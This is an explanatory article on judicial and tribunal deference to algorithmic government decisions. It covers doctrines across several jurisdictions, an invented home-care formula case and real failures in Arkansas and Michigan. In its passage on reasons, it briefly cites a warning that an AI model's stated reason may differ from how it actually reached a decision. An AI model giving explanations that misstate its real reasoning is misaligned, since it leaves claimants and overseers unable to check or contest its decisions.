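# Deference by Courts and Tribunals to Algorithmic Government Decisions

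## What deference means and where an algorithm enters a government decision

In administrative law, deference means accepting another body's conclusion, or giving it weight, because of who reached it or how, without deciding the question afresh. Judges and tribunal members routinely defer when people challenge official decisions about benefits, visas, tax debts, grants and permits. Government departments and other public bodies ("agencies") now use software to make some of these decisions and to help officials make many more. Courts and tribunals must therefore decide how much weight to give a program's output, using doctrines that judges developed for human officials.

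### Appeals and judicial review

A person who loses before an agency can often appeal on the merits, usually to a tribunal, a body outside the ordinary courts. The tribunal decides what the right decision is. Its members can question the claimant, take new medical evidence and replace the official's decision with their own. Australian lawyers say the tribunal stands in the shoes of the original decision-maker and looks for the "correct or preferable" decision, a phrase from *Drake v. Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs* (1979). In most US benefit programs, a hearing officer or administrative law judge, who often works inside the agency, does much the same job.

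Judicial review is narrower, because the court examines whether the decision was lawful, and a lawful decision can still be a poor one. Judges normally work from the administrative record, meaning the documents and evidence the agency had when it decided. If they find a legal flaw, they usually send the case back, and the agency may reach the same result again with better reasons. Some people have no merits appeal. A foreign student who is refused a Canadian study permit, for example, must ask the Federal Court for judicial review.

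In principle, deference is mainly a matter for courts, because a tribunal with full power over the merits has no obvious need to defer. But tribunal members depend on the evidence the agency sends them, and they can give an official's conclusion a great deal of weight even when no rule requires it.

### Why reviewers defer

The usual reason for deference is expertise. Agency staff see the same kind of case thousands of times and work alongside doctors, engineers or economists, while judges are generalists. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) argues that US courts found expert decisions hard to follow, and so came to check the procedure (whether there is a record and whether the agency gave reasons) instead of the substance. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" during the Supreme Court's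 deliberations over *Chevron*, a technical dispute about air pollution.

Delegated authority is another reason for deference. If the legislature gave a choice to an agency, a judge who remakes that choice overrides the legislature, even if the agency knows no more than the judge. Democratic responsibility is a related reason, because ministers and agency heads are elected politicians or answer to them, which is not true of most judges.

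Judges seldom cite workload as a legal reason for deference, though it probably explains a good deal of it. The US Social Security Administration handles as many as 2.5 million disability claims a year. No court system could hear more than a small fraction of those afresh, so some deference would survive even if nobody accepted the other justifications.

These reasons for deference can apply to different people. Expertise belongs to whoever knows the subject, authority to whoever the statute names, and responsibility to whoever a minister or voters can remove. In a conventional agency, one office tends to have all three. Software can separate them, for instance when a contractor's engineers understand the program but the officials with the legal power to decide do not.

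### The standards in the United States

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default rules for how federal courts review agency decisions, and it treats facts, policy and law differently. After a formal hearing, a court upholds the agency's findings of fact if they are supported by substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. The Supreme Court called this threshold "not high" in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a disability benefits case.

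Courts review policy choices under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, checking whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its choice rationally. Justice Byron White (1983) gave the standard account in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*. The federal road-safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts. It then dropped the order because manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently. The Court found this explanation inadequate, chiefly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency fails the test if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or offers an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Judges may not supply a reason that the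 agency did not give or substitute their own judgment for the agency's. They will uphold a decision of "less than ideal clarity" if they can follow the agency's reasoning.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, summarized the test as whether the agency's action was "reasonable and reasonably explained". The case concerned an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages for an 88-mile railroad in Utah. A lower court had faulted the study for analyzing too little of the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed, and repeated an older instruction that judges should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictive or scientific judgments. Agencies can cite that instruction when they defend a statistical model in court.

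The Supreme Court has moved in the opposite direction on questions of law. For forty years, under *Chevron* (1984), a federal court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, and judges must now use their independent judgment about what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's reading, known as *Skidmore* weight after a 1944 case. How much weight depends on the thoroughness, reasoning and consistency behind the reading, which give it what the Court called "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

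The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) lists three assumptions behind *Chevron*: that an ambiguous statute delegates the question to the agency, that agencies have greater expertise, and that they are politically accountable. These are close to the general reasons for deference, but the Supreme Court rejected each as a reason to defer on questions of law. It reasoned that many ambiguities are accidents of drafting and delegate nothing, and that judges can learn from an agency's experts without letting them decide. It also held that interpreting a statute is legal work, which does not become policymaking because an agency is involved.

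The Court, however, left deference on facts and policy in place. Courts also still defer where a statute grants an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then decides independently where the discretion ends and, within those limits, requires only reasoned decision-making. Such language is common in benefit programs. *Loper Bright* may therefore change less for a person who challenges a benefits formula than its fame suggests, though that depends on whether the formula's output counts as law, policy or fact.

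### The standards elsewhere

Canadian courts defer on more questions than American courts do, but they examine reasons more closely. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), a case about whether the Toronto-born son of two Russian spies had lost his Canadian citizenship, the Supreme Court of Canada held that courts should generally presume that reasonableness is the standard of review. Under that standard, a court upholds a decision that is rational and justified, even if the judges would have decided otherwise. This normally covers an agency's reading of its own statute. The main exceptions are constitutional questions, legal questions of central importance to the legal system, disputes over which of two administrative bodies has jurisdiction, and cases where the legislature has provided an appeal to a court. Judges start from the reasons the decision-maker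 gave, look for a coherent chain of analysis, and expect fuller justification when the consequences for the individual are severe.

The British test for the substance of a decision is traditionally looser. It comes from *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v. Wednesbury Corporation* (1947), in which a cinema owner failed to overturn a ban on children attending on Sundays. A court intervenes only if the decision is so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. British judges decide questions of law for themselves, and they examine a decision more closely when fundamental rights are at stake.

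Australia's High Court declined to follow *Chevron* in *Corporation of the City of Enfield v. Development Assessment Commission* (2000). Australian judges decide questions of law without deferring, although they may give weight to an expert body's view of the facts. They do not review the merits of a decision, which are for the agency and the tribunal, and a factual mistake is not by itself a ground for a court to intervene.

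EU courts apply a manifest-error test to complex technical or economic assessments by EU institutions. Judges check the procedure, the reasons and the accuracy of the facts, but otherwise intervene only if there is an obvious error. *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005) concerned a merger that the European Commission had blocked based on predictions. The Court of Justice held that, even under this test, judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it can support the conclusions. However, national authorities make most benefit and visa decisions in Europe, and national courts review those largely under their own standards.

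### Rules, models and language models

"Algorithm" covers several kinds of software that go wrong in different ways. The oldest kind is coded rules, where a programmer takes a rule from a statute or manual, such as a reduction in benefit for each dollar earned above a limit, and writes it as instructions. The same inputs always give the same output, and anyone with the code and enough time can trace how. These systems typically fail because the data is bad or the code does not match the rule.

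Analysts build a statistical model by estimating from past cases which features went along with which outcomes, rather than by writing the rule themselves. The software then turns a new person's features into a score or a predicted number. Some models have a few weights that fit on a page, while others combine hundreds of variables in ways that their builders cannot put into words. A model can be accurate on average but badly wrong about a person who resembles few of the past cases. If the past decisions gave people too little, the model will reproduce that.

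Language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text by predicting what comes next from patterns in very large collections of writing. Agencies use them to summarize files, answer questions and draft letters or reasons for decisions. The output reads fluently whether or not the file supports it, and the same request can produce different wording on different days.

The type of software does not determine how much it decides. A simple coded rule may issue penalties by itself, while an elaborate model may only sort an official's inbox. In an automated decision, the software produces the result without a person considering the individual case. In decision support, it gives a score, a recommendation or draft reasons to an official, who formally decides. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because an official who approves every recommendation in a few seconds is still formally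 deciding each case.

### How much of this there is

US federal agencies must report their uses of artificial intelligence every year, so the country's published count is unusually detailed. The latest inventory covers 2025, and the White House Office of Management and Budget last updated it in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses, including 445 that are "high-impact", according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the high-impact uses.

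The total leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that the total also includes projects that agencies have not yet deployed and others that they have retired (about 9 percent). NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in a year, mainly because the agency changed what it reported. GovExec puts overall growth at 105 percent and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 percent, using different totals for 2024. Much of the list does not involve decisions that anyone could appeal, but 17 of the Social Security Administration's uses, or 52 percent of its list, support service delivery and benefits processing. The federal count excludes state agencies, which run home care under Medicaid and pay unemployment benefits.

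The high-impact label matters more here than the total. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directed agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to AI that could have significant impacts. The test is whether the software's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not, many of them because the software was not the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that this can be "really hard to tell" when software informs a person, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the software is part of the process at all. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk, such as testing, monitoring and appeals.

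### From 56 hours to 32

An invented case shows how the pieces fit together. Ruth has advanced multiple sclerosis, lives at home in an American state and takes all her food through a tube. The state pays for a carer. A statute promises the care "reasonably necessary" for her to stay at home and leaves the method of measuring it to the agency. For three years a nurse has visited, used her judgment and set the figure at 56 hours a week. Then the agency switches to a formula, which its manual gives as follows:

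weekly hours = 14 + (6 × daily tasks needing full help) + 18 if the person is tube-fed

Ruth needs full help with washing, dressing, moving about and eating. Under the manual she should get 14 + 24 + 18 = 56 hours, which is what the nurse gave her. The program gives her 32. The assessor truthfully ticked "does not eat by mouth" on the questionnaire, but the programmer had coded that answer as "needs no help with eating" and had limited the 18-hour supplement for tube feeding to people who need help with eating. Ruth therefore loses 6 hours for eating and the 18-hour supplement, which leaves 14 + 18 = 32, where the 18 is for the other three tasks.

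An official has to sign the decision. Her screen shows the questionnaire and the number, but not the steps between them. She may depart from the number in exceptional circumstances, with written reasons and a supervisor's approval. She has forty other files to finish that day, and she signs. This may be partly automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output without checking it enough, but short staffing is also a large part of the reason. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the description in its title to an IT official at the US Agriculture Department. Formally, Ruth's case is one of decision support, and a federal agency in the same position could argue that the formula was not the principal basis for the decision.

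Ruth appeals. The tribunal can decide the matter again, and its members take the hearing seriously. They have the questionnaire, the printout and the decision letter. Ruth's doctor writes that 32 hours is unsafe but does not say how many would be safe. A witness for the agency testifies that every claimant goes through the same formula and that the contractor tested it. The members check the questionnaire line by line and correctly find that every answer is true. They have no figure of their own to replace 32, so they accept the one that the responsible official adopted. In some programs, a regulation would have required them to apply the agency's formula.

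Ruth then goes to court. State courts apply their own review statutes, but many resemble the federal one, so this example assumes the federal standards apply. Her lawyer argues that 32 hours cannot be the care "reasonably necessary" for her to live at home. The judge reads the statute independently, as *Loper Bright* requires, and concludes that the legislature left the method of measurement to the agency. The judge also asks whether substantial evidence supports the tribunal's factual finding, and the record contains an accurate questionnaire, a printout and sworn testimony. Starting from the presumption of regularity, which is that officials did their duty properly unless a challenger shows otherwise, the judge rules against Ruth.

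The official, the tribunal and the court never multiplied six by four, because each had a respectable reason to rely on the step before. The official relied on the formula because her agency had adopted it. The tribunal relied on the official because she runs the program, and the court relied on the tribunal because it had held a hearing.

The official could have noticed that Ruth's health was unchanged since last year and asked why she had lost 24 hours. The tribunal could have asked for the manual and done the calculation itself. The judge could also have intervened. A tribunal that does not explain why an unchanged patient needs 24 fewer hours has arguably ignored an important aspect of the problem, which is a failing under *State Farm*. A Canadian court would want reasons that matched the stakes for Ruth. In Britain, inadequate reasons from a tribunal are an error of law, so a higher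 tribunal could send the case back. An Australian court could do less if the only complaint were a factual mistake, so the tribunal's hearing on the merits is likely to be her best chance there.

The tribunal could catch this error by arithmetic only because the formula was a short coded rule in a manual it could obtain. Suppose instead that a contractor had fitted a statistical model to several years of past allocations, very few of them for people who were tube-fed. By Brookings' count, contractors are involved in 72 percent of the fully deployed uses in the federal inventory whose origin the agencies disclosed. The model might still give Ruth 32 hours, but there would be no faulty line of code to find and no calculation in the manual that came to 56. To show that the figure was wrong, the tribunal would need the model's test results for people like Ruth, or an expert to examine the model.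 Someone who qualifies for state-funded care probably could not afford the expert.

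## The case for giving algorithms the deference agencies already receive

Ruth's judge treated the algorithm roughly as federal judges have treated agencies' technical work for decades. Some scholars think this is right, provided the agency can show that the software works. In the best-known defense of this position, *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) asked whether US agencies could lawfully use machine learning (statistical models that find their own patterns in data) to write rules and decide individual cases. They concluded that this "can comfortably fit" within existing doctrine, but accepted that an agency could use a model lawfully and still use it badly.

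### A thermometer with an objective

The argument for deference is that an agency does not hand its power to anyone when it relies on a machine-learning model. Officials choose the model's objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximize or minimize, such as the number of wrong predictions. They also decide what follows from each output, and they can reject a result or switch the system off.

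Coglianese and Lehr compare the model to the thermometer that food-safety officials use in deciding how cold to keep fish. They also cite *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), in which the Federal Communications Commission used a private company's measurements of local radio audiences to limit how many stations one firm could own. The court found no improper delegation, because the Commission still decided which combinations of stations served the public interest. Coglianese and Lehr think software is safer than a private company in one respect, because a company has its own interests, while a model optimizes whatever officials specify. This contrast is slightly overstated, because a contractor often builds the model and makes many of the design choices.

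The thermometer comparison also applies to the duty to give reasons. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese 2021) points out that an official who fines a food processor for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer reads accurately, but does not have to explain how it works. An agency that relies on a model would likewise describe the type of algorithm, disclose its objective, and show from tests that the results meet that objective at least as well as the existing process does. It would not have to explain why a particular person got a particular score. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr 2018) similarly argues that an agency can satisfy the demand for transparency by explaining a model's purpose, design and basic functioning.

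Coglianese also makes the more ambitious claim that automation could serve the aims of administrative law better than officials do. A national program depends on thousands of officials, some of whom depart from their instructions in ways a model does not. A model may also predict better. The Department of Veterans Affairs adopted one to predict which veterans were at high risk of suicide, and one of its psychiatrists said that trained experts are "no good at it". Coglianese and Lai argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that a tool should be judged by whether it outperforms the people who do the job now.

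Coglianese does not think agencies should always receive deference for how they design or run their systems. Under *State Farm*, he says, they would have to give basic information about a system's purpose and operation and show that they had considered the key design options. They would probably also have to show through audits and validation that the system produces the intended results. Such testing could have saved Ruth's hours. If the tribunal had required the contractor's test results, the agency would have had to show that the program matched the manual, and one test case with a feeding tube would have revealed that it did not.

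### How much error courts have tolerated

In the United States, the Constitution may also entitle people to a hearing before the government takes a benefit away. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. Coglianese and Lehr think models should do well under this standard, because developers can estimate an error rate from test data before anyone's benefits depend on the model.

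Coglianese and Lehr looked at how much error courts have tolerated. In *Mathews*, 3.3 percent of decisions were reversed on appeal, which the Supreme Court thought low enough to do without a prior hearing. Another court accepted 4.4 percent in a dispute over pollution cleanup orders. Courts have objected to rates of about 50 percent and 74.6 percent. There isn't much of a pattern between those extremes. One court called 18.96 percent "slight", while Justice William Brennan, in a dissent, called 11.67 percent a "high risk of error". Coglianese and Lehr suggest that a model with an error rate below 5 percent would presumably pass.

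A comparison based on reversal rates is admittedly loose, since those rates miss everyone who was wrongly refused and never appealed. One proposal is a delay between the model's prediction and any loss of benefits, so that people could ask for a hearing and the agency could collect data on reversals.

But an average error rate does not show who bears the errors. Suppose a model assesses 10,000 people, 200 of whom are tube-fed, and gives every tube-fed person too little care and everyone else the right amount. The model is wrong every time for people like Ruth, yet its error rate is 2 percent, well below the suggested line.

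### What the Supreme Court said about nuclear waste

Defenders of this position most often cite *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about radioactive waste. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote the opinion, which the Court issued eighteen days before it decided *State Farm*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had drawn up a table of the environmental effects of producing and disposing of reactor fuel, for licensing boards to use when considering new plants. The table assumed "zero release," meaning that long-lived waste would never escape from the Commission's preferred kind of repository, in deep underground salt beds, once it had closed.

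Nobody in the Supreme Court seriously disputed that safe storage was likely, but the parties disagreed over whether the Commission could keep the remaining uncertainty out of individual licensing decisions. A lower court had ruled that it could not, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0.

O'Connor gave three reasons for tolerating the assumption. It served a limited purpose, because separate programs would choose the disposal method and the site. It was also one line in a table in which the Commission deliberately overstated other harms, for example by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository closed. Finally, the Commission was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

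Later courts and scholars mostly quote the last of these, but the others also mattered to the opinion's reasoning, as did the Commission's candor. The Commission had published how water might get into the salt, including through geological faults, a meteor strike and human intrusion, and its staff had modeled where contaminated water would flow. O'Connor also contrasted this kind of scientific judgment with "simple findings of fact", which would probably make her opinion less helpful to an agency citing it in a benefits case.

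### What was wrong with the models that courts rejected

Lower courts have usually followed *Baltimore Gas*. In *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), a district court upheld a federal model that projected the decline of beluga whales in Cook Inlet. The judge, quoted by Coglianese and Lehr, said that some predictive error "is inherent in the nature of mathematical modeling". A challenger who finds flaws in a model therefore does not necessarily win.

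Their other example is weaker than they suggest. In *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2011), a district judge declined to choose between experts who disagreed about a model of pesticides in salmon streams. An appeals court reversed that judgment in 2013 because the agency had not justified several assumptions, including that fish would be exposed to lethal concentrations for 96 continuous hours.

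The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal rules, has done most to set the limits on this deference. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), it reviewed emission standards for new coal-fired power plants, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had chosen with the help of an economic forecasting model. The court upheld the standards, but it required agencies to explain a model's assumptions and methodology and to make the assumptions and data public. It added that responsibility for the policy had to remain "with the agency rather than the computer".

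The same court rejected the use of a model in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994). The EPA had listed methylene diphenyl diisocyanate (MDI), an ingredient of polyurethane foams, as a high-risk air pollutant. An EPA program let factories offset emissions of one pollutant by making extra cuts in another, but ELR's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1994) explains that they could not offset high-risk pollutants this way. To estimate how much MDI people near a plant might breathe, the EPA used a generic model of how pollutants disperse in air. The model assumed that the pollutant was a gas, but MDI is a solid at ordinary outdoor temperatures. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the court, accepted that a generic model need not fit every chemical perfectly. But this one had no rational relationship to MDI's known behavior, so the court struck down the listing.

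In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2001), a court reviewed nitrogen oxide limits that the EPA had set using a model of the electricity industry. The model projected how much fuel power plants in each state would burn by 2007, but plants in some states had already burned more than that in 1998. The court sent the projections back because the EPA had not explained the mismatch, though it did not object to the use of a model. The EPA kept its figures and explained them at greater length, and the court upheld them in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2004). A successful challenge to a model may therefore lead an agency to explain its results more fully without changing them.

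A judge could recognize each of these defects without following the mathematics, by comparing an assumption or a projection with something already known about fish, MDI or fuel use. This gives Coglianese and Lehr only limited support, because a machine-learning model may contain no assumption as easy to understand as "the pollutant is a gas". *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes this point about the whale case. The judge there could discuss growth rates and killer whales because each variable stood for something in the world, whereas an argument over a machine-learning model might be about the choice of optimization algorithm. *Appalachian Power* is more encouraging for the review of opaque software, because anyone with the right data can compare a model's outputs with what happened.

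### After Loper Bright

All these cases predate *Loper Bright*. *Seven County*, decided eleven months later, is the best evidence that deference on facts and policy survived it. Kavanaugh contrasted the independent reading of statutes with the deference due to an agency's use of its discretion, and he told judges not to "micromanage" choices within a broad zone of reasonableness. But *Seven County*, like *Baltimore Gas*, concerned the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not dictate what they decide. Neither case was about whether an individual had received what a statute entitled them to.

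Scholars still argue over how much deference remains. Miller (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, says *Loper Bright* does not address findings of fact, although the Court remarked in passing that the Administrative Procedure Act makes review of factfinding and policymaking deferential. Bolinder (2026) wants judges to be stricter about whether an agency acted lawfully and more lenient when reviewing its discretionary choices for arbitrariness. That approach would help an agency that had clear authority to use a model and only had to defend the model's quality.

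Part of Coglianese and Lehr's 2017 argument relied on *Chevron*. They asked whether a statute that tells "the Secretary" to decide something allows the Secretary to leave the decision to an algorithm, and they expected courts to accept the agency's answer. They warned that the standard might change, and it since has, so a judge would now answer the question independently.

### Whether a benefits score is like a pollution forecast

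The thermometer comparison works best where there is something to check the reading against, as when an inspector puts two thermometers in the same ice water. A model that predicts disability awards learns from past awards, and its developers usually test it against more past awards. A good result shows that the model imitates officials well, but the officials may have been wrong. Also, unlike the fish's temperature, the number of hours of care that is "reasonably necessary" for Ruth does not exist as a fact until somebody applies that standard to her.

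*Machine Rulemaking* explains why *Baltimore Gas* fits some uses of algorithms better than others. Courts give agencies special deference partly because of their expertise. The Food and Drug Administration knows a great deal about drugs, but if it defends a rule by showing that it built a model well, the dispute is about computer science. The agency may still know more about that subject than the judge, but less than a computer science professor who submits a comment, so the note recommends that courts make sure agencies answer such comments.

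The other ground for deference is uncertainty, which comes from the question rather than the tool used to answer it. An agency could use a sophisticated model to find the date of a claimant's last doctor's appointment in a medical file, but a clerk could find the same date by reading the file. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no such way to check its prediction, and nobody has been able to check it since, because more than forty years later the United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from commercial reactors. By contrast, a state that doubted its care formula could send nurses to reassess a few hundred people and have an answer within months.

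The most important difference, at least for people like Ruth, is between a general rule and an individual decision. An agency that bases a pollution rule on a model normally has to publish the proposal and answer significant comments. Companies, states and environmental groups hire engineers to challenge the model, so the record already contains the expert dispute when a judge reviews it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association knew how MDI behaves because its members made and used it. A person who challenges a benefits score has only one file and often no lawyer. If 200 people each lose 24 hours of care a week, no single appeal shows the pattern.

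Defenders of deference can fairly answer that an agency can adopt its scoring model through a public rule, and experts can then contest it in the usual way. That would meet part of the objection, but public debate about a model can settle only whether it is good enough in general. O'Connor approved a single figure for every nuclear plant because any plant, whatever its features, would add waste to the same repository. Licensing boards still heard evidence about health effects in each case. The care a person needs depends almost entirely on that person's particular features, so the reasoning of *Baltimore Gas* supports deference to the choice of a formula much more than deference to the number the formula gives Ruth.

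Some writers who accept deference in principle would therefore vary its strength. *Judicial Deference to Agency Action Based on AI* (Mallett 2023) proposes factors for courts to consider when deciding how much deference to give an AI-based action. Under this approach, an agency's use of AI does not automatically increase or reduce the deference it receives. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that courts have less need to examine the model when officials use AI much as they would use a search engine and can check what it finds. When AI does more substantive work, such as drafting a proposed rule from the public comments and past records, the post argues that courts should look harder at the model and sometimes reject its use.

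### Correlations and reasons

A different objection is that a correlation is not a reason, however well the agency has tested it. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, argues that machine-learning models threaten core values of administrative law because they are opaque and their correlations are nonintuitive. An agency is supposed to announce its criteria and connect its means to its ends. Bell also notes that machine learning is less useful for estimating the effect of an intervention, which is often what a regulator wants to know. Coglianese and Lehr concede much of this. They write that analysts can explain mathematically how a model optimizes its objective, but cannot say that X causes Y and that the agency should therefore regulate X.

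*Machine Rulemaking* gives an invented example that shows how strong the objection can be. An FDA model predicts that oral drugs with a certain chemical structure and certain ingredients will cause serious side effects in children. Nobody knows why the combination would be dangerous, and past data do not confirm that it is, but the model's earlier predictions have been good. The FDA orders extra testing for such drugs.

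Ordering extra tests because a model found an unexplained pattern seems defensible, partly because the tests would show whether the model was right. Refusing someone a benefit for the same reason would be much harder to defend. A statute normally sets the criteria for eligibility, and a model that receives data on every statutory factor may still put nearly all its weight on one of them, or on something else it has inferred.

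The usual reply is that the reasons officials give are no more reliable as a guide to how they actually decided. An official may refuse a claim out of irritation or habit and then justify the refusal by citing the medical evidence. Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), courts have generally refused to question officials about how they reached a decision, and Coglianese and Lehr say that the law has never required judges to "peer into the minds of government administrators".

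Courts make an exception for pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. Such an inquiry needs emails and witnesses, and it is unclear what would replace them when a model makes the decision. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) warns that an AI model's stated reason may differ from how it reached its decision.

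The reply is right that courts do not insist on a true account of an official's psychology. But *Machine Rulemaking* argues that people who expect to explain themselves tend to avoid decisions they could not justify. Officials also have some idea of the purpose of the program they administer. The paper gives the example of a model that begins to delay only the claims of people named Daniel. A conscientious official would notice the mistake long before getting that far, though officials have plenty of prejudices of their own.

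A stated reason also gives the claimant something to contradict, whether or not it was the official's actual reason. If the agency writes that Ruth can feed herself, her doctor can reply that she cannot. If the agency can say only that people with her answers tended to receive 32 hours, she can check that it recorded her answers correctly, but it is hard to know what other evidence would help. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge this difficulty when they discuss cross-examination, writing that it will "seldom if ever" be easy to tell why a model made a particular prediction or what evidence would correct a mistake.

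## The case for withholding deference when an agency relies on an algorithm

Coglianese and Lehr asked whether an agency that relies on a model can pass the tests that courts already apply. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, think this question overlooks why courts defer to agencies. An agency might still pass the tests after losing the qualities that justified deference. In their view, agencies earn deference through expertise, flexibility and judgment, so officials who hand their judgment to software they do not understand weaken their claim to deference.

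### Why agencies have power at all

The argument begins with the US Constitution, which gives legislative power to Congress and barely mentions agencies. But the Supreme Court has let Congress delegate much of that power to them, mainly for practical reasons. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), it said that Congress "simply cannot do its job" in a complex society without delegating. Congress need only give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Calo and Citron infer that delegation depends on agencies knowing more than legislators and adapting faster. If an agency only buys a program, Congress could have bought it directly.

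Coglianese and Lehr think a model's objective function supplies the intelligible principle. Calo and Citron doubt that giving a computer a quantity to maximize is much like Congress instructing officials. They also say that Coglianese and Lehr confuse the intelligible principle test with the reasons behind it. Their objections matter for deference because a court can uphold a delegation and still ask how much weight the agency's conclusions deserve.

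Calo and Citron conclude that agencies should adopt a tool only if it strengthens the agencies' claim to govern better than the legislature could. They do not want agencies to give up technology. Nor do they propose a new standard of review, so withholding deference is an extension of their argument, though a natural one. They wrote before *Loper Bright*, so their argument now bears mostly on facts and policy. The premise is still in use after *Chevron*, however. Dorf (2026), in *Deference and the Rule of Law*, thinks *Loper Bright* was wrong and still justifies deference by agencies' expertise and political accountability.

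### Who understood the program in Arkansas

The main evidence on expertise comes from Arkansas. Until 2016, nurses there visited physically disabled people who received home care under Medicaid, asked them 286 questions and set their weekly hours of care, up to 56. The state then replaced the nurses' judgment with an algorithm from a nonprofit called InterRAI, which sorted people into 23 categories. A software vendor implemented it. Calo and Citron report that the people who sued had lost an average of 43 percent of their care. The program treated an amputee as having no foot problems. It gave someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same hours as someone with quadriplegia alone.

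Officials admitted they did not know how the system worked. At the trial, Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, asked the algorithm's designer, Brant Fries, to work through one plaintiff's case by hand. Fries found a mistake that the agency had missed. The federal judge barred the agency from automating these decisions until it could explain them.

The expertise behind the program belonged to Fries rather than the agency, and it was in a slightly different subject. Fries testified that statistical software had searched thousands of possibilities to find what best explained why one person costs more to care for than another. That is useful for planning a budget, but the nurses had been assessing how much help a particular person needed. Nobody at the agency could say how well the program's results matched the nurses' assessments.

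The Arkansas case is weaker evidence against algorithms in general. The program was 17 pages of code in a language that, according to Fries, any programmer could understand. De Liban found its errors by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people. If a legal aid lawyer could do that, so could the agency, which suggests that its ignorance came from neglect rather than anything inherent in the software.

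Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, warn of another, slower danger, that badly managed AI can "hollow out the human expertise inside public bureaucracies". An agency may understand its program well in the first year, when the nurses who used to set patients' hours of care are still there to notice a strange result, but ten years later it may employ nobody who has done that work.

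### Flexibility, judgment and accountability

Automation can make an agency less flexible in individual cases but faster at changing a rule for everyone. In Arkansas, the agency could not move a person out of a category even if that person's needs changed. But a programmer can correct a rule for every claimant overnight, while retraining thousands of officials takes months. Calo and Citron accept that agencies could in principle stay flexible by updating their software, but are skeptical after two decades of evidence. An agency probably still has a claim to deference based on flexibility if its own staff can change the program and it has a working process for unusual cases.

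In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which looked for fraud without any official checking the findings. One of its methods was to average a person's earnings over a whole quarter. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job, the average would be about $462 a week, and truthful reports of no income for the other seven weeks would look false. An official using judgment could have asked when the person stopped working, or whether a false statement was deliberate. The state demanded penalties of 400 percent and took money from wages and tax refunds. It later reversed 64 percent of the fraud findings it reviewed.

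But legislatures do not always want individual judgment, and agencies may lawfully replace some of it with rules. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Social Security Administration use a published table to decide whether jobs existed that a disability claimant could do. The table combined age, education, work experience and physical ability, and claimants could still argue that it did not fit them. Individual judgment can also allow favoritism, which Arkansas officials said a computer would avoid. Coglianese (2021) concedes that an automated state might be less empathic, but cautions against overstating the empathy of the present one. The loss of judgment therefore weakens an agency's claim to deference mainly where the statute calls for judgment, as the phrase "reasonably necessary" does in Ruth's case.

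Political accountability depends on people outside the agency being able to tell what officials chose. A state judge also stopped the Arkansas system, because the agency had not told the public during rulemaking that software would replace human decision-makers. Calo and Citron say that an agency that wants to cut care for some group should announce the cut rather than hide it in a program. Coglianese is more hopeful and suggests that algorithms may prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" than officials. Both views could be right, because a program carries out its instructions exactly, including those that no minister or agency head knew about.

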